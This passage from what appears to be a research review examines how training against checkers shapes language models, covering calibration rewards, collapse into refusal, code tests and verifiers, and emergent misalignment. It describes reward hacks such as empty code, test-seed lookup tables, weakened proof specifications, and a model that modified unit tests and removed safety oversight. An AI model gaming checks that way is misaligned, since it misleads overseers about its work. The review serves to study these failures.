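Calibration got worse in the 14B family, hardly changed between the 32B chat and reinforcement learning models, and improved a lot from V3 to R1. If a model is overconfident in every confidence band, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Assuming these models were overconfident in every band, average confidence rose from about 72% to 78% between the 14B chat and reinforcement learning models, but fell from about 77% to 66% between V3 and R1. R1's training included more than answer checking, so the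 comparison doesn't show which part helped.

### Rewarding stated confidence

Instead of making a model choose between answering and abstaining, a developer can ask for an answer with a confidence attached and reward both. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used this reward:

R = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence between 0 and 1. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure for probability forecasts.

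If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². Its derivative with respect to q is 2(p − q), so the reward is highest when the model states the true probability. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 10% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.01 if the model states 10% confidence and −0.8 if it states 100%.

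The correctness term is essential because the Brier score alone gives a perfect score to a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Some other scoring rules can favor such an answer even with the correctness term. Under a logarithmic score, an answer with an honest confidence of 50% earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while the deliberately wrong answer earns 0.

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B using a version of GRPO with no KL penalty. One set of runs used HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, but the researchers had removed some of those paragraphs. Another set used mathematics problems. The researchers also tested each model on five or six datasets outside its training task.

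| | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HotpotQA** | | | | |
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| **Mathematics** | | | | |
| Before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
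| Correctness reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Correctness and confidence | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced calibration error on the trained tasks, although Damani and colleagues write that it hurts calibration. On HotpotQA, the model trained for correctness gave wrong answers 37% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37. The two figures match to within about two percentage points in the other three cases. A model that claimed near-certainty on every question would produce this pattern, and on HotpotQA the trained model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. These results suggest that calibration improved on the trained tasks because accuracy rose toward a confidence that was already far too high. On the other datasets, accuracy rose less and calibration error grew.

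Most of the improvement in calibration came from the confidence reward, not the prompt to analyze uncertainty. The model trained only for correctness had never practiced stating a confidence, but prompting it to analyze its uncertainty first, as the other model did, lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the confidence reward still had an error of only 0.09 when the researchers told it to skip that analysis.

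A developer can also leave the answering model unchanged and train a second model to predict whether the first model's answers are right. This worked almost as well, but it requires running two large models. The better of two such classifiers had a calibration error of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the corresponding other datasets. For mathematics, the errors were 0.10 and 0.27. Neither approach was well calibrated on unfamiliar tasks, where an error of 0.21 is still large.

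### When an error penalty silences a model

Training a model to abstain is riskier than training it to state its confidence. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found that the reward described earlier (+1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining) can teach a model to refuse questions it can answer.

In one of their simulations, the model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 20% chance on the rest, and the penalty for a wrong answer is 4.5. The break-even confidence is 82%, so the ideal model answers only the easy half. Answering gains 0.45 on average for an easy question and loses 3.4 for a hard one. Until the model can tell easy questions from hard ones, answering loses overall, and training makes it less likely to answer any question.

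Recovery is slow because the model seldom tries answering again. If it answers with probability a, the reward's effect on that decision is proportional to a(1 − a), which is 0.25 at a = 0.5 but only about 0.001 at a = 0.001. The effect of the usual KL penalty shrinks by the same factor, so the penalty can't speed recovery either. Meanwhile, average reward rises from below zero to zero, so the training curve looks like steady improvement.

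Che and colleagues then produced the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a mixture of easy and hard trivia. On 500 held-out questions that the model could reliably answer, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000, which showed that the penalties on hard questions had made the model stop answering easy ones. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

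Not every error penalty causes this collapse into refusal. Che and colleagues chose a mixture of questions on which answering everything scores worse than refusing everything, and made the model choose between answering and refusing with its first token. In the simulated example, a penalty of 1 would not cause the collapse, because the average chance of being right is 55%, above the 50% break-even point. They point out that two earlier methods that reduced errors without runaway refusal both used a penalty of 1.

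GRPO adds another problem, because dividing by the standard deviation can cancel the penalty's size. In a group with one wrong answer and seven abstentions, the wrong answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and each abstention gets +0.38, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. Once answers become rare, training therefore behaves as though the penalty were 1.

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, encountered the same cancellation while trying to build a model that takes its required accuracy from the prompt. They set the error penalty at t/(1 − t) for a target t, which makes t the break-even confidence. An earlier attempt with this reward had produced a model that ignored the target. He and colleagues stopped dividing by the standard deviation, and gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets so that the large penalties there didn't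 destabilize training.

Their version of Qwen3-4B did respond to the accuracy target. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the model's average abention rate across eight benchmarks went from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered went from about 68% to 81%, still short of 90%. It did much worse on the obscure facts in SimpleQA-Verified, where its accuracy fell short of the target by 38 points on average. The model lost little ability. With a target of zero, meaning it should answer everything, it got 57.4% of all test questions right, against 58.2% after standard training. The zero target also appeared in about a tenth of the training prompts, which may have helped prevent a collapse into refusal, although He and colleagues did not test this.

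*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varies the reward for abstaining according to whether the model's other sampled answers to the same question were correct. Under the default settings, the reward is about +0.44 if three other outputs attempted an answer and all were wrong, and about −0.44 if all three were right. Across two models and three datasets, the method cut average calibration error, measured from token probabilities instead of stated confidence, by 30.8%. It wouldn't help a model that already always abstains, because a group with only abstentions provides no training signal.

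Che and colleagues propose having the model answer every question during training and report a confidence, then withholding low-confidence answers at deployment. Their method is close to Damani and colleagues' but gives correctness twice the weight. With equal weights, the expected reward is p², where p is the probability of a correct answer. This is flat at p = 0, so it gives no incentive to improve on questions the model always gets wrong. Doubling the weight on correctness makes the expected reward p + p², which does reward improvement on those questions. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of reliably answerable questions that cleared the confidence threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. The confidence came from a small probe that read the model's internal state, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could state its confidence in words.

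### Instruction following after reasoning training

An answer matcher also doesn't check whether a response follows instructions about format or length. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) built MathIF, a test of 420 mathematics problems, each with one to three constraints that a program can check, such as avoiding commas or answering in Chinese. They trained four Qwen2.5 models on mathematics in several ways. Supervised training used correct solutions from a larger reasoning model, QwQ-32B, so it is a case of training on filtered outputs. Reinforcement learning used GRPO with a reward for correct answers. Each cell in the table gives the score before training, after supervised training and after reinforcement learning.

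| Starting model | All constraints met | Average mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0% / 7.9% / 9.5% | 1.2% / 4.2% / 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0% / 7.9% / 10.5% | 13.6% / 23.1% / 28.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3% / 7.9% / 8.3% | 18.9% / 14.4% / 24.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8% / 8.1% / 7.9% | 20.7% / 29.1% / 32.6% |

Fu and colleagues describe a slight but consistent drop in instruction following. But in three of the four models, the drop after reinforcement learning was 2, 4 and 8 problems out of 420, which random variation in sampling could easily produce. Only Qwen2.5-7B had a clear loss, of 23 problems, and it lost even more after supervised training. These were base models that already followed instructions poorly, so their scores had little room to fall.

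The length of the reasoning seems to matter. In a separate experiment, Fu and colleagues further trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model by reinforcement learning, with the same correctness reward but different limits on response length. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, the model met all the constraints on 19.0% of problems, up from 17.1% before this training, but its average mathematics accuracy fell from 36.1% to 28.7%. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, constraint following fell to 14.3% and mathematics accuracy rose to 39.8%. Both runs used the same reward, so the check on the final answer can't fully explain the changes in constraint following.

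Some of the lost behavior is also easy to restore. Repeating the constraints at the end of the reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's MathIF score from 43.8% to 59.3% without training, although its mathematics accuracy on the same problems fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The step-by-step openings that Wei and colleagues forced had a similar effect on mathematics.

Reasoning can make a model worse at following instructions even when the model hasn't been trained to reason. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) prompted models to reason step by step before answering. IFEval scores fell for 13 of 14 models, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct dropped from 75.2% to 59.0%. Reasoning helped with some constraints, such as producing valid JSON or using a rare letter six times. It hurt when the model focused on content and missed a word limit, or added a helpful explanation that broke a rule. If a model answers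 directly before training and reasons at length afterward, comparing its scores therefore mixes this effect with the effect of training.

The gaps were much smaller in the larger reasoning models tested. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% on IFEval without extended thinking and 90.2% with it, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 85.2% and R1 scored 83.3%. In the newer OLMo 3 models, trained on both mathematics and constraint checks, IFEval and MATH scores rose together, so a model can evidently improve at mathematics without getting worse at following instructions when the reward covers both.

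## Code and agent tasks: tests, analyzers and what studies leave unmeasured

A program can pass its unit tests and still fail on inputs they don't cover. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, and the tests use [3, 1, 2] and [5, 9]. A program that starts from zero and keeps the largest number it finds passes both tests but returns 0 for [−4, −2]. Even a program that is correct for every list can be slow, hard to read or open to attack, and if it has access to files or accounts, it can change things nobody asked it to change.

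Kadam's review collects figures on the size of these gaps. When the EvalPlus project gave HumanEval, a popular set of short programming problems, 80 times as many tests, measured pass rates fell by up to 28.9%. On EffiBench, a benchmark of running time, GPT-4's programs took on average 3.12 times as long as human-written solutions. On SusVibes, which tests coding agents on real repositories, 57% of one agent's solutions worked but only 11.8% were secure. These figures describe what tests miss in the output of existing models but don't show whether training on tests widens the gaps.

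Better tests would catch the wrong programs that now pass. But more tests of the same kind would not show whether training makes correct programs slower or less secure.

### Wrong fixes in training data

Checker errors of this kind reach training data. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined the training data for SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open model that fixes reported issues in software repositories. The model's developers fine-tuned it on 5,016 recorded agent runs. They used each task's tests as a filter, keeping a run only if its patch, the set of code changes it produced, passed them.

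Rajan took 873 patches whose text differed from the reference fix and ran each patch and its reference fix on inputs written by a language model. The two behaved differently on at least one input in 60.7% of cases, and on an input that the issue describes in 19.4%. Many of these differences were harmless, such as a change in the order of results. Claude Opus 5.5 judged 6.9% of the 873 patches to be wrong fixes. When a second model also reviewed the patches, both models judged 6.4% wrong, and at least one judged 10.5% wrong. In R2E-Gym, another public training set, Claude Opus 5.5 judged 5.4% wrong. These figures come from the November revision of the audit, which first appeared in June 2026. Models from a single family wrote the inputs and made all the judgments, which were not checked against human labels.

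One wrong fix skipped the exact path that the test examined. Another checked for the random seeds used in the tests and returned answers from a prepared table. A third passed the tests but made a login service less secure by removing its HTTPS and signature checks.

Tests can accept many more wrong patches than these runs contain. Rajan asked models to write patches that pass the tests without solving the issue, using 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real repository issues. On 22.4% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 found a passing patch that behaved differently from the reference fix, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%. The rates fell to 8.2% and 21.8% when Rajan counted only differences on inputs that the issue describes. Reinforcement learning samples repeatedly and reinforces whatever passes, so a stronger model might find more of these patches than the recorded runs suggest.

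Better tests are also hard to write automatically. Of the tests a language model wrote to block the wrong patches, 61.9% also failed on the reference fix.

### Training on weak and strong tests

Rajan makes no claim about what a model learns from weak tests. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied this in a preregistered experiment, fixing the main hypotheses and analyses before the data existed.

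Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 problems from MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. In one version, a program earned the reward by passing the original tests, about 3 per task. In the other, it had to pass the extra tests from MBPP+ instead, about 105 per task. Everything else was the same, including the five random seeds, the 400 training steps and the lack of a KL penalty. Zhang then used the extra tests to score all the models on 292 problems outside the training set.

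The main hypothesis was that training on the original tests would lower performance on these held-out problems by less than 1.5 percentage points. A false pass is a program that passes the original tests but fails the extra ones. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and flagged the tasks where false passes occurred. Another registered test examined whether rewarded false passes would concentrate on the flagged tasks.

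Models trained on the extra tests finished 0.20 points ahead, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.75 points, well inside the margin. False passes made up 45.9% of the rewarded programs on flagged tasks and 2.1% on the others, so a quick check before training identified fairly well where the reward would be wrong.

The margin is wide for such a short training run, because both versions raised the held-out pass rate by only about 2 points. A loss of 1.5 points would have erased most of that gain, and even the 0.75-point bound is about a third of it. With five seeds, the experiment could not reliably detect a true gap between roughly 0.2 and 1.5 points. The result rules out a large loss for a small model over 400 steps, but it doesn't show that weak tests are harmless.

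The original tests did inflate the training score. Models trained on them earned 8.37 points more reward, with no matching gain on the held-out problems. Zhang classified all 2,821 rewarded false passes and found that 47.57% were actually wrong programs (95% interval 36.4% to 60.5%). The rest included correct programs that a faulty extra test had rejected and others that had hit a time limit. The larger test suite therefore also had errors, mostly from being too strict.

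Rewarding wrong programs did little visible damage because the untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program. False passes, which are wrong programs that pass the tests, also did not become a larger share of the rewarded programs as training went on. A correct program and a false pass in the same GRPO group get the same reward, so the reward doesn't favor either. The one way these rewards could do harm was through groups in which every passing program was a false pass, because all the positive reinforcement there went to wrong programs. These made up 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing program.

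Two other small models, deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, also stayed within the 1.5-point margin. Zhang ran both again for 800 steps and found no growth in false passes, but only the DeepSeek runs had enough statistical power for that result to be informative. In an exploratory analysis of held-out tasks where the original tests were weak, the Qwen models trained on those tests did 1.60 points worse than the others. The DeepSeek models differed by 1.39 points in the opposite direction, so the Qwen result may be noise.

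The experiment compares two rewards that both score whether a program works, and the final evaluation measures the same thing. Speed, security and readability could have changed under either reward without affecting these results.

### What studies of code quality measure

Most of the literature has the same gap. Kadam's 628 studies all propose or evaluate ways to improve the readability, speed or security of model-written code. Of these, 526 also measured correctness, but only the 70 mentioned earlier measured another quality they weren't trying to improve, such as the readability of code from a model trained to write secure programs.

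The share is no better for studies of training. Kadam puts 124 studies in that group, which covers supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning as well as work on cleaning the training data. Of these, 114 measured correctness and 15 measured another untargeted quality. (By coincidence, the review also contains 124 studies of feeding a tool's output back to an unchanged model, 12 of which measured an untargeted quality.)

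Kadam also counted what happened to correctness. Some studies evaluate several techniques, so the review has 737 results in all. In 561 of them, the targeted quality improved:

| Effect on correctness | Results | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | 257 | 46% |
| No clear change | 51 | 9% |
| Differed between settings | 65 | 12% |
| Fell | 27 | 5% |
| Not reported | 161 | 29% |

In this table, improving code quality lowered correctness in somewhere between 5% and 34% of results. The range is wide because 161 results are unreported. The share is 5% if correctness fell in none of them and 34% if it fell in all of them. Effects on other qualities, which Kadam calls "unknown, not neutral", are far more uncertain because about nine studies in ten did not measure them.

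There is also little reason to think the missing results resemble the reported ones. Researchers may be more likely to report a measurement that came out well, and those who run no tests may not notice that anything broke. PromSec, for example, is a method that rewrites prompts until an analyzer finds no security problems. Its developers judged whether the programs still worked mainly by comparing the structure of the code. Dai and colleagues ran unit tests instead and found that the share of programs that were both secure and correct had fallen from 32.2% to 24.5%.

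The table may also contain errors. A language model extracted the data, and although Kadam reviewed the model's decisions, an independent coder disagreed with 20.9% of the recorded directions of effect. Allowing for errors at that rate, Kadam estimates that correctness could have fallen in anywhere from 11 to 44 results. The counts also give a tiny change the same weight as a large one.

Researchers who measured side effects of training found both losses and gains. A preference-training method called LPO, which teaches models to avoid insecure code, lowered Mistral-7B's pass rate on a set of programming problems from 37.1% to 28.7%, compared with ordinary fine-tuning. SecureVibe, which trains coding agents to plan and test for security, raised the share of issues solved by 4.1 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, which doesn't measure security.

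In the review's one useful comparison for speed, 36.6% of a model's correct programs were slow after reinforcement learning that rewarded only passing tests. The figure was 15.0% when the reward also ranked correct programs by how close they came to an expert's running time. The test-only reward therefore left a large improvement in speed unrealized, but without a figure from before training, the comparison doesn't show whether training on tests made the programs slower.

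### Training on an analyzer's score alone

A developer who wants secure or tidy code could reward the model for passing a static analyzer's checks, but an empty file would also pass because it contains no code to flag.

In early experiments for *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that their model learned to output empty code or comments, which earned the full reward and did nothing. The developers of PurpCode, a project on training models to write secure code, similarly report that their models learned that "generating no code is always 'secure'" (quoted in Kadam). Skopin and Kotelnikov saw a milder form, in which penalties from an analyzer pushed small models toward shorter programs. Measures of readability have the same weakness. Kadam's review also describes a case in which effectively empty output scored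 100% on the Maintainability Index, a standard formula based on a program's length and complexity.

Filtering on the same check might do much less damage than reinforcement learning. Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are empty and always pass the analyzer, while the rest are real programs that pass half the time. Keeping only the outputs that pass raises the share of empty ones to about 2%. Reinforcement learning can raise it much further, because writing nothing is far easier to learn than writing secure code.

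The usual remedy is to require that the program also pass its tests. Yao and colleagues used this reward:

r = α · r_quality + (1 − α) · r_tests

Here r_quality is 1 if the analyzer finds no problem and 0 otherwise, r_tests is the share of unit tests passed, and α sets the balance between them. A program that can't run gets −1. The security analyzer traced whether untrusted input could reach a sensitive operation, such as a database query, without being made safe. The maintainability analyzer was MyPy, which looks for missing or inconsistent type information in Python code.

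This reward gives credit to programs that meet only one of the two goals. A clean program that runs but fails every test earns α, and a vulnerable program that passes every test earns 1 − α. These rewards are equal when α is one half. Multiplying the two scores instead would give both programs zero and reward only code that is clean and passes at least some tests. But a model that rarely writes such code would have little to learn from.

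On both of their security benchmarks, Yao and colleagues' 3- and 7-billion-parameter models produced more code that was both secure and correct when trained with the combined reward than with the other methods tested. However, Kadam points out that on one benchmark, a model fine-tuned on safe example solutions scored 86.6% for correctness, compared with 75.6% for the combined-reward model. The evaluation also used the same analyzers as the reward, so any flaw the analyzers miss would not appear in the results.

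Adding tests also introduces the tests' own errors. A program that recognizes the test inputs and returns stored answers can satisfy both the tests and the analyzer, though developers would not want to maintain it. Kadam notes that the stronger studies require code to pass tests and also evaluate it with a tool not used in training, but that few studies do both.

### Changes elsewhere in the system

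Agents that work inside other software raise a further problem because they can send payments or edit records. A correct run must make the requested change and leave everything else alone. Specialists in program specification call the first requirement the postcondition and the second the frame condition.

Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, tested whether automatic checks cover both the requested work and unrequested changes. AppWorld simulates everyday apps and WorkArena uses business software in a browser, and researchers use tasks from both for reinforcement learning. Abrich edited correct runs by hand. Some edits left out part of the work or entered a wrong value, and others added an unrequested change. A separate inspection of the saved data then established what each run had done.

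The checks were good at catching missing or wrong work but less reliable at catching unrequested changes. AppWorld's checks rejected all 168 runs with missing or wrong work, and WorkArena's passed such runs only when the omission made no difference. One AppWorld task is to ask several coworkers for their share of a dinner bill, and a run that sent one of the requests twice still passed. Duplicates like this passed in 6 of the 48 AppWorld tasks. In WorkArena, all 36 runs that filled in an extra form field passed when the check ran once, after the form was submitted. Checking after every entry caught only some of these changes.

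Passing the duplicate run is a checker error if the check is meant to confirm that the agent did the whole job properly, but not if it is meant to confirm only that the coworkers received their requests.

Abrich easily closed the AppWorld gap by requiring the exact number of new requests, or of new songs in a music queue. The stricter checks rejected all six duplicates and accepted the six correct runs. Abrich also applied them to 13 earlier agent runs that had passed the original checks. They still accepted a run in which the agent had started playing music without being asked. A developer can't easily list everything an agent might change besides the number of requests or songs.

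Three published reinforcement learning methods train on a set of tasks that includes the dinner bill, and each would give a run with a duplicate request the same maximum reward as a correct run. Abrich concludes that training would neither correct the habit nor encourage it, which is true between two runs that both succeed. But if an agent that repeats actions when unsure also completes more tasks, repetition is correlated with reward, and training could make duplicates more common. Nobody has yet tested this by training an agent and counting its side effects.

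Agents do make this kind of mistake. In AppWorld's own baseline results, 29 failed runs issued the same payment request twice. But Abrich wrote the edits after reading the checks' code, so the results from those edits show that the gaps exist but don't measure how often agents make mistakes that the checks miss.

### Proofs and the limits of a specification

A program verifier avoids the problem of untested inputs by trying to prove that a program meets its specification for every possible input. The specification is a formal statement of what the program must do. In practice, the verifier also needs hints in the code, such as a statement of what stays true each time a loop repeats.

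Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, rewarded the model using verifiers. They gave credit for partial proofs because the model learns nothing from a plain pass or fail when every attempt in a group fails. The verifier breaks each task into statements to prove, called obligations, and reports which ones failed. Ma and colleagues sorted the obligations into categories and computed a weighted average of the share proved in each.

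For code generation, the score gives a weight of 1.0 to the share of the program's required results that are proved, and 0.5 to the share of safety conditions, such as staying within the bounds of an array. Suppose a task has four required results and two safety conditions, and the model proves everything except one of the results. Its score is (1.0 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5, or 0.83. The number of results and conditions is fixed before the model starts, so the model can't raise its score by giving itself easier things to prove.

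Even a verifier is open to reward hacking. A model can weaken the specification until almost any program meets it, or insert a statement that tells the verifier to assume what it should prove. Ma and colleagues check for both and set the rewards so that neither pays:

| Attempt | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Proof of an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
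| No attempt submitted | −1.5 |
| Proof that assumes what it should prove | −2 or lower |

After training, the model wrote both a program and a complete proof on 93.5% of held-out tasks from DafnyBench, a collection of programs in a language designed for verification, up from 66.1%. The same training with a simple pass/fail reward reached 71.0%. On SWE-Proof, which is based on real issues in Python projects, the share rose from 56.3% to 100%.

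As with Lean, a proof establishes only the formal statement. One of Ma and colleagues' examples is a function that searches a list for a value. The specification requires that any position the function returns contain the value, and that the value not appear earlier in the list. A function that searched the list ten times before answering could meet this specification, and so could one that is hard to read. Specifications can also leave out part of the intended behavior. If the specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in order, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The audit would not flag this function, because the model would not have changed the specification.

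Specifications are harder to get right for real software. The typical SWE-Proof specification runs to 117 lines, compared with 16 in DafnyBench. For each issue, the verifier checks a separate Python program that models how the fix should behave, rather than the repository's own code. When Ma and colleagues also had the agent write the patch for the repository, the share of held-out issues whose patch passed the project's own tests rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. The agent never saw those tests, so this is good evidence that it also got better at fixing real software. But more than a quarter of the patches still failed, and the tests checked the others only on chosen inputs.

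## Narrow fine-tuning: how far a small training set changes general behavior

Most experiments on narrow fine-tuning train a model on written examples, without a checker. They show how far a small training set can change behavior on unrelated prompts, but not how often training against a checker causes such changes. A few experiments use reinforcement learning with a score, and these are the most directly relevant to models trained against a checker.

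After training on a narrow set of flawed examples, models have suggested crimes and praised Nazis. These effects are much stranger than the weaker chat answers and lost refusals described so far.

### Insecure code and its controls

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't mention the flaw. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" A language model judged the answers, and coherent answers that scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment counted as misaligned. About 20% of answers were misaligned, according to a follow-up by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), *Conditional misalignment*. When the prompts evoked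 a coding task, the share rose to 65%.

Betley and colleagues also trained two control models. One was trained on answers containing secure code. The other was trained on the same insecure code as before, but the users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control showed broad misalignment in the original tests. The secure-code control makes it unlikely that fine-tuning on just any coding task would have this effect. The teaching control shows that learning to write insecure code isn't enough to cause it, since only the requests differed. Betley and colleagues suggested that the model becomes misaligned when malice is the natural explanation for the answers.

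Later work has somewhat weakened the evidence from both controls. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the secure and insecure datasets share less than 5% of their prompts, so the comparison is less controlled than it sounds. As a tighter control, they trained a second model for 12 of their 13 harmful datasets, using the same prompts with good answers. These models showed almost no increase in misalignment, which is stronger evidence that the answers cause the change, not the topic or format.

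Dubiński and colleagues retested the teaching control with seven GPT-4.1 models. On ordinary questions, the models gave almost no misaligned answers. When the same questions came with a note about preparing class materials, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3%. In GPT-4.1, giving a harmless reason for the insecure code limited the misalignment to certain prompts but didn't prevent it.

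### The persona explanation

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from the text it first trains on, and that fine-tuning on flawed answers strengthens a malicious or careless character because this makes those answers more probable. That character also behaves badly on other subjects, which would explain why training on bad code can lead to bad advice about money. One model in the paper, fine-tuned only on incorrect car maintenance advice, suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

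To test this idea, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into features that often match recognizable concepts. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Measure about 2.1 million features in GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code.
2. Pick the 1,000 features whose activity rose most on the test questions.
3. Add each feature to the original model's activity and see whether its answers become misaligned.
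4. Subtract the strongest features from the misaligned models and see whether their answers improve.

Wang and colleagues call the strongest of these features the toxic persona feature. It responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several other strong features respond to sarcasm.

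This explanation also fits the earlier gradient formula. If insecure code and criminal advice both become more likely when the same character gets stronger, their gradients will overlap, and training on one will make the other more likely.

Wang and colleagues found the effect in reinforcement learning too. They trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini with graders that rewarded inaccurate answers on health, law, car maintenance or code, and misalignment appeared in many of these runs. A score carries far less information than a written example, so the model wasn't simply copying the style of a badly behaved model. Some of the trained models referred to a "bad boy persona" in their reasoning. Such remarks may not be a reliable warning, because *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that training only on final answers can also change a model's written reasoning. Wang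 and colleagues designed their graders to reward wrong answers, whereas an ordinary checker does so only by mistake.

Two later papers support parts of the explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the persona representation before training any misaligned model, which makes the representation a more plausible cause than one found only afterward. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) finds that misaligned fine-tuning strengthens features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay, and weakens those for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity. But most of the features with the largest changes had no obvious connection to alignment.

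In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue against explaining emergent misalignment by a general evil persona. They took 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way and measured how far the original model's internal representation of each prompt was from its average representation of the fine-tuning data. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models. The −0.73 correlation probably overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of any single answer, because they averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best-performing layer of each model.

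The format of the training data mattered as well. When Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as Python functions, or insecure code as conversational advice, the share of misaligned answers fell by about half on average. They also tested whether all misaligned models share one internal direction that controls the behavior. Removing a medical-advice model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the direction taken from an insecure-code model raised them to 15.28%.

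These results count against a single persona that switches on everywhere, but a model could still learn a bad character that appears mainly on prompts resembling its training data. Li and colleagues' most direct comparison is also less clear than its average suggests. When they simply instructed models to act evil, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.08 but ranged from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another.

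The persona explanation fits less well when the training data is harmless. *Position* (2026) reports misaligned answers after fine-tuning on unusual aesthetic preferences (5.88% of coherent answers) and on scatological preferences (4.52%). Another group had reported 4.01% after training on insecure code. The setups differed, so the ranking means little, but training answers don't need to be malicious to cause some misalignment. Perhaps odd tastes also suggest an unpleasant character, but if almost any dataset can suggest one, the explanation predicts very little.

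### Training on reward hacks

Fine-tuning on insecure code only loosely resembles the ordinary case of a model learning to satisfy a checker. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor et al., 2025) studied a closer case and reported that fine-tuning on demonstrations of reward hacking in harmless tasks also leads to misaligned behavior.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, built a dataset of this kind from 1,000 tutoring conversations. In each one, a user says how they will grade the answer, and the assistant pursues the grade at the expense of substance, for example by padding the text with keywords from the rubric or hitting a word count regardless of whether the content is correct. After fine-tuning on these conversations, GPT-4.1 chose reward-hacking answers to multiple-choice questions more often, and other kinds of failure also got worse. The training answers resemble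 the empty answers that constraint checkers accept. But Chen and colleagues selected every example for being flawed, while the outputs that pass a real checker usually include many good ones.

Wang and colleagues studied two copies of a model from the o3-mini family, trained by reinforcement learning on the same programming tasks. One copy had a weak grader that didn't detect when the model modified the unit tests, and by the end of training it cheated about 80% of the time. The other had a stricter grader and almost never cheated.

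Both copies scored 0% on the main misalignment test, so neither gave answers like recommending bank robbery. But the cheating copy was more likely to answer confidently when a question required tools it didn't have, and to remove safety oversight that stood in the way of its goal. Since the copies differed only in their graders, this is some of the best evidence that a checker's errors can change behavior on unchecked prompts.

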